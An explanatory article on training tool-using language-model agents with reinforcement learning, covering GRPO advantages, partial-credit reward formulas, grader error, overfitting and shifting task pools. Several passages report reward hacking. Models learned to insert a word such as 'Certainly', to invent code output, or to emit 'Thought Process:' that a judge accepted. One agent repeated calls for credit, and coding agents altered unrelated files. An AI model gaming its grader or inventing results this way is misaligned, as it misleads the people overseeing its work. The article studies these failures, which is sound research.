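# Evaluating tool-using LLM agents: reward signals versus task completion

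## How is a tool-using agent trained and tested?

A tool-using agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It receives an instruction, calls software such as a calendar or a code editor, reads the result and acts again. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training updates the model to make the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. The average reward usually rises during training, which is some evidence that the agent now gets more done, but the reward, the test score and the amount of work finished can diverge.

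### The agent loop

An agent might be asked to move a meeting to Thursday and tell one colleague about it, within ten turns. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and limits, sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools. The model first outputs a call to search the calendar. The harness runs the search and appends the result, called the observation, to the conversation. The model then processes the longer conversation and outputs a call to change the date, then another to message the colleague. Its fourth output is plain text reporting that the job is done. The loop ends because that output contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and adds that the closing message may also be a question to the user.

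A turn is one model output, usually with a tool call, followed by the environment's reply. Usage varies, which matters when comparing turn limits. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. An attempt is one full run at a task, from the instruction to the ending. Papers also call this a trajectory, rollout or episode.

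Some agents end an attempt by calling a special tool instead of writing a closing message. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent with a submit command that takes no arguments and ends the attempt. The coding agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) has a finish tool for the same purpose.

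The harness can also force an attempt to end. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its test software Inspect, lists limits on turns, messages, tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), time and cost. Some attempts also end because of a crash or because the model refuses the request. How a harness counts towards a limit can decide the outcome. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a question-answering agent to use a search engine. When the agent makes a malformed call, their harness inserts a line telling it to rethink and counts the call as one of its allowed actions. Anthropic warns in its manual for building agents on its Claude models that the closing message takes a separate turn. An agent that needs ten turns of tool calls and has a limit of ten will do all the work but still end with an error for reaching the limit.

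Anthropic's software labels each run by how it stopped, with separate codes for the turn limit, the spending limit and a crash. These labels don't show whether the agent completed its task. If an agent asked to move a meeting ends with a confident closing message, the software records a normal finish whether or not the agent moved the meeting.

### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

Training an agent requires scoring each attempt with a number, called the reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sort rewards by their source: a model trained on people's preferences, a language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule that a program can check. Rules suit agents well because tool calls leave records or results to inspect. Golubev and colleagues ran a project's own software tests on the code their agent left, and gave a reward of 1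 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, built imitations of the office programs Jira and Confluence and computed the reward entirely from the list of tool calls, with partial credit for each correct field.

The training algorithm then has to determine which behaviour to reinforce. A reward of 1 on an easy task means little if every attempt earns it. According to Yang and colleagues, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dominate current practice. PPO trains an extra model to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, where it compares attempts at the same problem with one another and needs no extra model.

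GRPO starts by sampling a group of G attempts at one task, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. The grader, the program that decides whether an attempt counts as a success, scores them and produces rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage means the attempt did better than its group's average. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token the model generated in the attempt, from the first tool call to the closing message. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in the contexts where they occurred, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

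For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the model being updated by its probability under the model that produced the attempt, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training increases this product. Clipping removes the gain from moving the ratio more than a small distance from 1 in the direction that increases the product, which keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much. In Jin and colleagues' version, the objective averages these terms over the generated tokens of each attempt and then over the group, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

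Dividing by the standard deviation scales advantages by an amount that depends on the task's difficulty. When one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65; when seven in eight succeed, each success gets only about +0.38. Together AI left out the division to avoid this dependence. With or without it, if every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Golubev and colleagues drop such attempts from the update.

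An agent's conversation also contains text that the model did not write, such as search results, error messages and calendar entries. Training on those tokens would make the model more or less likely to produce the tool's words, so developers mask them, which keeps the tool output in the conversation for the model to use but excludes it from the update. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found that masking raised a small search agent's average score over seven question-answering sets from 34.53 to 36.07, with gains on five sets and no difference on two. The result comes from one model and the gap is modest, though the reward curve also fell substantially without the mask. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) also masks tool output.

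Agent attempts take a lot of computing because each one requires many queries to the model and a working copy of the environment. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 8 attempts as the typical group size for agents. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate desktop programs, uses groups of 8 attempts with a limit of 50 steps each. Golubev and colleagues used groups of 10.

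### Eight attempts at moving a meeting

Suppose the agent with the ten-turn budget makes eight attempts at its task. In three, it moves the meeting, tells the colleague and stops. In another three, it stops before finishing; in one of these, for example, it changes the date but never sends the message. The last two attempts hit the turn limit. In one, the agent has moved the meeting and told the colleague by its sixth turn, but it keeps checking the calendar until the harness cuts it off. In the other, it is still searching for the meeting when its turns run out.

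If only the three clean finishes earn a reward of 1, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. A clean finish gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and every other attempt gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.775.

| Attempts | Ending | Meeting moved and colleague told? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Agent stopped | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
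| 4, 5, 6 | Agent stopped | No | 0 | −0.775 |
| 7 | Turn limit | Yes | 0 | −0.775 |
| 8 | Turn limit | No | 0 | −0.775 |

In attempt 7, the calls that moved the meeting and informed the colleague were correct, but the update makes them less likely because it gives them the same negative advantage as the pointless checking that followed. Likewise, if attempt 2, which succeeded, searched the calendar twice for no reason, the second search gets +1.29 like everything else in that attempt. Over many groups, useful calls should appear more often in successful attempts and the noise should partly cancel, but within a single attempt the signal doesn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones.

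Judged by the state of the calendar and the colleague's inbox, four of the eight attempts (50%) completed the task. If the agent must also stop by itself, three did (37.5%). Test builders use both rules. Together AI's validation score credits an agent only if it submits its work and passes all the tests, so attempt 7 would fail. Inspect still scores an attempt after a limit has cut it off. According to its manual, the verdict can be expected to be "incorrect" in nearly all such cases, but a grader that checked only the calendar and the inbox would pass attempt 7.

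Both ways of counting can be defended. The user who wanted the meeting moved has got it moved, but an agent that does not stop runs up costs and may spoil its own work. Together AI describes coding agents that reach a correct fix within ten steps and then alter unrelated files. In response, it excluded attempts that hit a limit from the training update, though not all developers do this.

### Reward, test score and completion

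The 0.375 in the example is a mean training reward. Each point on a training chart is the mean reward over the tasks in the current batch, under the reward rule the developers chose. This mean is a success rate only if the rule gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Golubev and colleagues, for instance, subtract a penalty from the reward for attempts that run past a set number of steps, so their mean reward can fall while the share of passing attempts stays the same.

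To test an agent, developers stop updating the model, run it on tasks that were kept out of training (held-out tasks), and report the share that the grader passes. Golubev and colleagues trained on 7,249 programming tasks and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real software problems. Their starting model solved an average of 11.4% of these in a single attempt. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts raised that to 20.5%, and two stages of reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the score on another held-out set, made up of tasks from May, went from 36.5% to 35.0%, a change within the margin of error.

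In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a customer and an attempt succeeds if the final database matches a target. In two runs with different reward designs, about 56% of training attempts passed. On 50 separate tasks from the benchmark's successor, with four attempts at each, one agent passed 68% and the other 54%. The model had scored 58% before this training, so one run gained ten points and the other lost four, despite their similar pass rates in training. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap between the two agents to a lower learning rate in the weaker run, rather than to the reward design. The test also used a different model as the customer, and the agent always chose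 its most probable next token, whereas in training it had sampled with some randomness.

Vissa and colleagues reported average rewards of 0.95 to 1.00 in four office scenarios, but each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts, and they trained and scored the agent on the same prompts. They acknowledge that these results show a fit to the training tasks and do not measure performance on new ones. In their fifth scenario, the agent must move a ticket to a new status. The reward is 0.25 per tool call, up to a maximum of 1. Before training, the model called the status-changing tool nine times in one attempt and received the maximum reward.

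Users care about actual task completion, meaning that the agent achieved the requested result without causing forbidden side effects. A held-out score estimates this only as well as the grader and task descriptions allow. The page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Princeton HAL, a university site that compares agents, lists known faults in 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If the answer key is wrong, an agent can fail after doing exactly what the customer asked, or pass without meeting the request. The score can therefore be higher or lower than the true completion rate, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

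## What does the training reward measure?

A reward given only for finished tasks gives an agent nothing to learn from until it starts finishing some. Developers therefore often add partial checks for whether a tool call is well formed, names the right tool, and has correct arguments. Each check covers only one part of the attempt, so an agent asked to reschedule a meeting can pass most of them without moving it.

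### Format, tool names and arguments

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) published a reward of this kind in *ToolRL*. Later projects that reused it include *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which trained a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters, and *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026). The training data give the correct tool calls for every turn of a conversation, and a program compares the agent's calls for that turn with these reference calls.

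The format part of the reward is 1 point if the output has the required tags in the right order, and 0 otherwise. It measures only layout, so a correctly tagged call that deletes the meeting still earns the point.

The program scores tool names by dividing the number of distinct names that appear in both the agent's calls and the reference by the number that appear in either. Because repeated names count once, an agent that moves the right meeting and then uses the same tool to move two others still scores 1.

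The argument parts of the reward compare argument names and then their values, which must match exactly. An agent can get every argument right except the date.

The total is

R = format + 6 × (tool names + argument names + argument values) / S − 3

where S is the highest possible match score: 1, plus the number of reference calls, plus the number of arguments in them. Rewards run from −3 to 4. Suppose the reference for one turn is a single call to the calendar's "move" tool with three arguments, for the meeting, the date and the time. S is then 5. An agent that gets only the date wrong matches 4 of the 5 and earns 1 + 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 2.8, and the meeting is now on the wrong day.

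The comparison also penalizes some calls that work. If the reference call searches for the meeting by title, an agent that finds it by attendees loses points, even though its search works just as well. The reward involves no check of the calendar afterwards. It also scores each turn separately, with the earlier conversation taken from the training data, so it doesn't measure whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes or finish a task.

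### Additive and gated credit

Qian and colleagues' formula adds the parts together, so a call to the wrong tool can still earn points. Suppose the calendar also has a "copy" tool that takes the same three arguments. A call to "copy" with the right meeting, date and time gets nothing for the tool name but full marks for the arguments. It again earns 2.8, even though it leaves the old meeting in place and creates a second one.

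*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a leak of credit and proposes a gated reward. A call to the wrong tool earns 0. The right tool earns 0.4, getting every argument name right adds 0.3, and getting every value right adds another 0.3. The program averages these scores over the reference calls and adds a small term for format, which the table leaves out.

| Call | Meeting moved correctly? | Additive reward (−3 to 4) | Gated reward (0 to 1) |
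|---|---|---|---|
| "Move", everything right | Yes | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| "Move", wrong date | No | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| "Move", all three values wrong | No | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "Copy", all arguments right | No | 2.8 | 0 |

Gating removes the credit for the copied meeting, but the agent still gets 0.7 for moving a meeting to the wrong day, and the same 0.7 for moving the wrong meeting to the wrong day at the wrong time. The reward also doesn't penalize extra calls, so an agent that makes the correct call and then cancels the rest of the week's meetings gets the full reward.

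Some additive rewards may not leak in this way. *ToolSample* (2025) describes Qian and colleagues' design as checking argument names only if the tool name is correct. If so, the "copy" call would earn −2. The published formula has no such condition, so whether the reward leaks depends on the code each project ran.

Liu and colleagues tested the change on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. With the gated reward, the model scored 72.2% on API-Bank, a test of tool calls. It scored 65.3% with the additive reward and 64.8% with a binary reward that credits only fully correct answers. On a second benchmark, BFCL V3, the scores were 62.9%, 60.1% and 57.4%, in the same order.

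Some of that gain comes from how training examples are selected. Liu and colleagues also use the reward to choose which examples the model sees next, so a different reward changes both the examples and their scores. When they trained on all the data instead, the advantage of gated over additive credit on API-Bank shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4. The two rewards also differ in scale and in how strictly they treat a partly correct set of arguments, so even the smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

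### Paying for activity and for progress

The rewards above need a reference answer for every turn. Rewarding each tool call instead takes less work. Vissa and colleagues did this in their ticket scenario, with a bonus of 0.25 per call and a maximum total of 1. The reward doesn't penalize excess calls or calls to tools that don't exist. Four calls that only read the ticket would therefore earn 1.00 and leave its status unchanged.

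Such a reward also gives GRPO little to learn from, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same task. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model already averaged 1.00, so its attempts hardly differed in reward. Vissa and colleagues kept the scenario as a control and excluded it from their main claims.

The more careful rewards also subtract points for duplicate or malformed calls, but an agent can still accumulate points for partial success. In one attempt, the agent had to create both a Jira sub-task and a Confluence page. It created the page but repeatedly sent the sub-task's parent in wrong formats. It scored 0.52 without ever creating a valid sub-task.

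In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared four formulas for rewarding progress. They wrote questions that break down into sub-questions, each answerable with one tool, and ran the tools locally so that a program could check after each call whether the call had solved a sub-question. In the formulas, p is the number of tool calls and q is the number of sub-questions solved, which can't exceed p. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each formula and kept the rest of the reward the same.

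The table compares three hypothetical agents on a question with four independent sub-questions. The cautious agent makes one call and solves one sub-question. The scattershot agent solves all four in twelve calls, and the efficient agent solves all four in four calls.

| Reward | Cautious (p = 1, q = 1) | Scattershot (p = 12, q = 4) | Efficient (p = 4, q = 4) | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
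| q/p | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | Left tasks incomplete |
| q | 1 | 4 | 4 | Overused tools, with much lower precision |
| q²/p | 1 | 1.33 | 4 | Training was unstable |
| 2q/(p + 1) | 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | Best balance of precision and completeness |

The first two results follow from the arithmetic. Under q/p, the cautious agent already has the maximum reward, so another call can't raise it and may lower it. Under q, the eight wasted calls don't reduce the reward. Ye and colleagues attribute the instability of q²/p to its "discrete reward distribution", but p and q are whole numbers, so all four formulas give discrete values. They didn't test this explanation separately.

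The formula Ye and colleagues prefer, 2q/(p + 1), is inspired by the F1 score, which balances precision (the share of calls that solved something) against completeness (the share of sub-questions solved). With n sub-questions, F1 would be 2q/(p + n), so the two agree only when n is 1. F1 gives the cautious agent 0.40 and the scattershot agent 0.50, but the formula they used ranks the cautious agent higher, even though it left three-quarters of the task undone.

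The counts p and q must cover a single step, not the whole attempt. The full reward applies the formula whenever p is above zero and considers the agent's final answer only when p is zero. If p covered the whole attempt, an agent that had used any tool could never get a reward for its answer. With per-step counts, all four formulas give an agent that makes one call at a time a reward of 1 if the call solves a sub-question and 0 if it doesn't. The formulas can lead to different behavior only when the agent makes several calls in one step.

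Training with the preferred formula and GRPO raised precision on Ye and colleagues' own test set from 27.4% to 47.8%, and completeness from 27.7% to 47.4%. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the same model's success rate rose from 5.9% to 6.9%, while a different training algorithm raised it to 11.9%. With this reward, the model learned to solve more sub-questions per call, but little of that improvement carried over to completing customers' requests.

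### Final outcomes and model judges

An outcome reward checks only the result of an attempt, such as the state of a database or the final answer. It comes closest to measuring task completion, but it covers only what the developer thought to check. For example, if an agent is asked to move a meeting and tell a colleague, a program that checks only the calendar gives full reward even if the agent never tells the colleague. Ye and colleagues' reward for a final answer requires only that the correct answer appear somewhere in the output, so an agent can earn it by listing five candidates without determining which one is correct.

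Outcome rewards also treat all failures alike, and some developers use partial credit to rank them. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave each tool-calling attempt a 1 for complete success and a 0 otherwise. For failed attempts only, a language model also judged what share of the listed criteria the agent had met. The team normalized these scores among the failures, halved them and added them to the advantage.

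This can reinforce a failed attempt. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. Each failure starts with an advantage of about −0.38. A failure whose criteria score lies more than about 0.76 standard deviations above the average failure ends up with a positive advantage, so the update makes its actions more likely. That is the purpose of the design, since a near miss contains useful steps, but it also reinforces whatever made the attempt fall short. (The team's search agent has a different reward, which combines a judged answer with a format score and penalties for repeated or excessive searching.)

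A language model can also judge the whole attempt. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) splits a question-answering agent into a planner, which searches the web and runs code, and a summarizer, which writes the answer. A judge model reads the planner's tool calls and decides whether they are sufficient for the question. The reward averages several such verdicts and subtracts penalties for repeated or faulty calls. A planner that runs every search it needs can therefore earn the full reward even if the summarizer misreads the results and gives the user a wrong answer.

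Li and colleagues argue that a judge can more easily tell whether the agent gathered enough information than whether the answer is right. To test this, they labeled 925 attempts by hand and had a large model, Qwen3-235B, apply both checks. The model matched the human labels 65.3% of the time on the final answer (F1 76.2) and 74.6% of the time on tool-use completeness (F1 84.6).

These figures support the claim less firmly than they seem to. Suppose Li and colleagues calculated F1 in the usual way, with success as the positive class, and compared both checks with the same human labels. The completeness figures then imply that people accepted at least 70% of the attempts. A grader that passed every attempt would therefore have matched the human labels at least 70% of the time, more often than the answer check did. The figures also imply that the completeness check correctly rejected only about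 42 of the 925 attempts. In addition, a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B, produced the rewards during training, and Li and colleagues don't report how often its judgments matched people's.

The completeness reward helped in training. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with it scored 82.7% for completeness on ordinary questions, compared with 69.6% when trained on judged final answers. That measure is nearly the same as the reward, but scored by a larger judge. On public questions with known answers, the gain was about half as large, from 45.2% to 51.6%.

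### How much grader error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that training on a grader's verdicts often works even when the grader disagrees with people on a quarter of attempts. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write answers to medical, legal and financial questions. A grader model scored each answer against a list of weighted criteria. They screened 52 models as graders and selected 12 for training runs. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained models on separate questions.

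Graders that agreed more closely with the frontier models did not reliably train better models. On one mixed set of medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B as the grader and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B agreed better with the frontier models. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, came within 0.01 of the best grader on average and cost about 99% less than the frontier models. Plesner and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, so another project couldn't have known in advance to choose it.

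Training with two of the graders lowered some models' scores. LFM2 24B had the weak agreement one might expect of a bad grader, with an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical questions. Training with it left the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting score, although the 8-billion-parameter model still improved on those questions. Qwen3 8B, which was used to grade a model of its own kind, had an F1 of about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's, yet training with it also pushed scores below the starting point.

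Two graders with the same agreement score can therefore have opposite effects, and the study does not identify which errors caused the difference. It also covers only one model family and one training setup, with no controlled repeats and no dedicated test of whether models learned to exploit a grader's biases. Response length drifted during training, and none of the tasks involved tools.

Experiments that add errors on purpose give better evidence about the cause. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and corrupted the test results at random. In their main experiment, they inverted every result for a group of attempts. At error rates up to 20%, the model's score stayed within 1 point of that of a model trained without added errors, though the confidence intervals are consistent with a loss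 of about 3 or 4 points. The score was 2 points lower at a 30% error rate and substantially lower at 40%.

GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. If the grader swaps every 0 and 1 in a group, each advantage keeps its size and changes sign. In the eight-attempt example, the three clean finishes would get −1.29 instead of +1.29. When this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

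(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, the average signal still points the right way but has 60% of its strength, and at p = 0.5 it vanishes. Errors that hit single attempts scramble the ranking within a group, and they seem to lower the score more than errors that hit whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single attempts flipped (based on only two runs) and 0.891 with whole groups flipped, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

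*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general rule for random errors. It defines J as the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. If J is above zero, noise mainly slows learning. Graders with the same overall accuracy can have different values of J. On the same assumptions as before, the 74.6% agreement of Li and colleagues' completeness check is consistent with a J anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on how many of its errors were incorrect attempts that it accepted.

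The rule assumes that the model can't influence when a grading error occurs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, using a perfect grader that they corrupted in specific ways. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final score. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

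Training suffered much more when the grader wrongly accepted answers that shared a recognizable feature. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, the model learned to be roughly right and stopped improving. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word, but its progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and invent the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports scores of 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Egashira and colleagues found that performance can collapse even when the grader initially passes very few wrong answers, because training makes the rare trigger common.

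Model judges can have triggers of this sort without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye saw a milder case when they replaced their Python tests with a judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller one accepted were less likely to be correct. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model was exploiting a particular weakness.

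No single accuracy threshold separates safe graders from harmful ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet Li and colleagues' agent improved with a judge even though a larger model from the same family agreed with people only 74.6% of the time. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 used a Qwen model. They also found no study that measured how grader errors affect the training of tool-using agents, so applying any of these accuracy levels to such agents is an extrapolation.

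Tests that accept incorrect programs can also inflate the training reward without harming the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on Python problems whose tests let some incorrect programs through, and compared them with models trained on repaired tests. The tests stayed leaky throughout training, but the models did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by 0.2.

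## Why can reward rise while task completion does not?

A badly designed reward, such as a bonus for every tool call, can rise while the agent gets nothing more done. Rising reward can also be misleading when the grader makes no mistakes. The agent may have learned only the tasks it trained on, the tasks being averaged may have changed, or the test may use different sampling settings from training. Training updates can also penalize useful tool calls, making the agent worse as training continues. Identifying which of these happened usually requires records other than the average reward.

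### Fitting the training tasks

An agent that practices the same few tasks can learn answers that work only for them. Vissa and colleagues trained office agents that earned near-perfect rewards on their few training prompts, and read through the tool calls. The trained agent looked up a parent page before creating a new one under it, filled in the nested arguments correctly and stopped without making duplicates. They reasonably take this as evidence against reward hacking, but an agent that had memorized the right arguments for those prompts would make the same calls. They propose testing next with new names and new combinations of parent and child items.

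How much an agent's training carries over to new tasks depends on how different they are from the ones it trained on. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models separately in each of five text environments, including a simulated web shop, a search engine and a grid world. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, which shows that it had learned something about shopping in general.

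The gains were much smaller in other environments. The ten trained models gained 15 to 79 points in the environment where each was trained, while their average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7. In the worst case, the larger model rose from 67.0 to 88.8 in the grid world where it was trained but fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in the web shop.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary experiments at Meta, scores in unseen environments dropped as scores in the training environment improved. This is more worrying than Xi and colleagues' results, where eight of the ten averages for unseen environments were small gains. The studies used different models and partly different environments, so we can't tell from them whether a small gain or a loss is typical. The Meta team also found that adding small amounts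 of irrelevant text to what the agent observes during training made it more robust in other environments.

To detect this kind of fitting, developers need to score each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on the training tasks, on held-out tasks from the same environment, and on tasks from a different environment. If only the training score rises, the agent has fitted its training prompts. If the held-out score also rises but the score in the different environment doesn't, the agent has learned the training environment but not a more general skill.

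### A changing pool of tasks

GRPO learns nothing from groups with identical rewards, so developers often discard them. *DAPO* (2025) describes dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing tasks until the batch is filled with only those that have mixed results. The stricter method in *ReNCE* (2026) uses a task only if the model succeeds in at most half of its attempts, and permanently removes tasks that the model solves more than 80% of the time. Filtering concentrates training on tasks the model can still learn from, but the average reward then covers a different set of tasks at each step.

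Suppose an agent's ability never changes. In a pool of 100 tasks, it always solves 20, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the remaining 40. The developers first remove the tasks it always or never solves. They then add new tasks based on its failures, and the agent solves these new tasks 10% of the time.

| Tasks used for training | Average reward | Success on the original 100 |
|---|---|---|
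| All 100 | 0.40 | 40% |
| The 40 it solves half the time | 0.50 | 40% |
| Those 40 and 10 new tasks | 0.42 | 40% |
| Those 40 and 40 new tasks | 0.30 | 40% |

The curve rises by 10 points and then falls by 20, with no change in what the agent can do.

Filtering can also hide real improvement. With groups of eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, every group that passes the filter contains at least one failure, so the average reward on a chart of only those groups can't exceed 7/8, or 0.875. If an agent's failure rate on every task fell from 10% to 1%, the charted average would rise only from about 0.82 to about 0.87, which would look like a plateau.

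The horizontal axis can mislead too. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), results with dynamic sampling usually count updates to the model as steps, while the number of sampling steps may be, for example, five times larger. If the model solves a task with probability p, the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure is

1 / (p × (1 − p)) − 1

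That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and about 100 at p = 0.99. Two runs that look equally long on a chart may therefore have used very different numbers of attempts.

Some developers also create new tasks during training. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent for an online shop this way. After every 12 batches, a language model reads a sample of the agent's attempts and describes its recurring mistakes. The system then generates up to 10 new tasks that target those mistakes. For example, if the agent keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, the new tasks involve products that are easy to confuse. The system also discards groups of attempts that all score 0 or all score 1, so the pool changes in two ways at once.

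A fixed test can measure progress in such a run, but the reward curve can't. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, training on targeted tasks raised the agent's success rate in a single attempt from 66.4% to 74.9%, while training on a fixed set of general tasks raised it only to 69.0%. Wang and colleagues also started from a model they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, which scored 74.3%. The general tasks lowered its score to 68.1%, and the targeted tasks raised it to 78.1%. The test used different customers, orders and products from training, so memorized records can't explain the gains. But it used the same tools and shop policies, so the results don't show whether the agent would do better in another kind of business.

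Detecting a shift in the pool requires a record of every task sampled, including the discarded ones. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, describes how one type of task's share of the training data can grow and then shrink even when developers sample it at a constant rate. The filter discards groups from that type while the model always fails, keeps them once it sometimes succeeds, and discards them again once it always succeeds. The mix in the study's runs could not be reconstructed because the surviving logs did not identify the discarded groups. The simplest safeguard is to score each checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks. If that score stays flat while the training curve moves, a change in the pool is a likely cause.

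### Sampling in training, greedy decoding in tests

Agents sample their tokens during training, but many tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Suppose that at the decisive point in a task, the model gives the right tool call a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%. Greedy decoding then succeeds every time, while sampling succeeds 60% of the time. If training raises the 60% to 95%, the average reward rises by 35 points and the greedy test score stays the same.

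Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, using a 4-billion-parameter agent that clicks and types through simple web pages. They had already fine-tuned it on demonstrations. The test had 55 episodes, with five variations of each of 11 tasks. The agent solved 27 of them (49.1%) with greedy decoding, but it succeeded only 32% to 38% of the time when it sampled its tokens. More consistent choices could therefore have raised the training reward considerably without improving the test score.

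They then ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate (the size of each update), the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and other settings. No run produced a credible improvement in the greedy score. The best gained 3.6 points, or two episodes, with a 95% interval from 0 to 10.9. When they repeated one promising setup with six training seeds, it averaged 49.7%, almost exactly its starting score. Adding test variations, using screenshots instead of text, or moving to an 8-billion-parameter model didn't produce a credible gain either.

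Gan and colleagues describe these tasks as largely mastered, but the success rate was only 49%. That average combines tasks that the agent almost always solves with others that it often fails. On the tasks of intermediate difficulty, its success rate began at 37.1% and reached 42.9% in the best run, a difference of two episodes out of 35. So the agent had room to improve, but training didn't produce a credible gain.

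To check that their training could work at all, they measured the agent on 119 tasks and picked ten where sampling succeeded more often than greedy decoding. On one of these, which required drawing a line, the agent never succeeded with greedy decoding but succeeded 58% of the time with sampling. The same training raised greedy success on the ten tasks from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 percentage points (interval 8 to 40). Five of the six runs improved by at least 12 points, and one got worse.

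Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps only when sampling already beats greedy decoding, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The ten chosen tasks also started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement. Choosing tasks partly for their poor greedy results can also exaggerate later gains if some of those results were bad luck. In principle, GRPO can improve on the starting model's greedy choices. Suppose the right call starts at 40% and the wrong one at 60%, so greedy decoding picks the wrong one. Sampling succeeds less often here than greedy decoding would on a task it gets right, but training can still make the right call the most probable one. Comparing sampling with greedy decoding still takes little compute, and running both on the same checkpoint and tasks directly measures how much of a gap comes from decoding.

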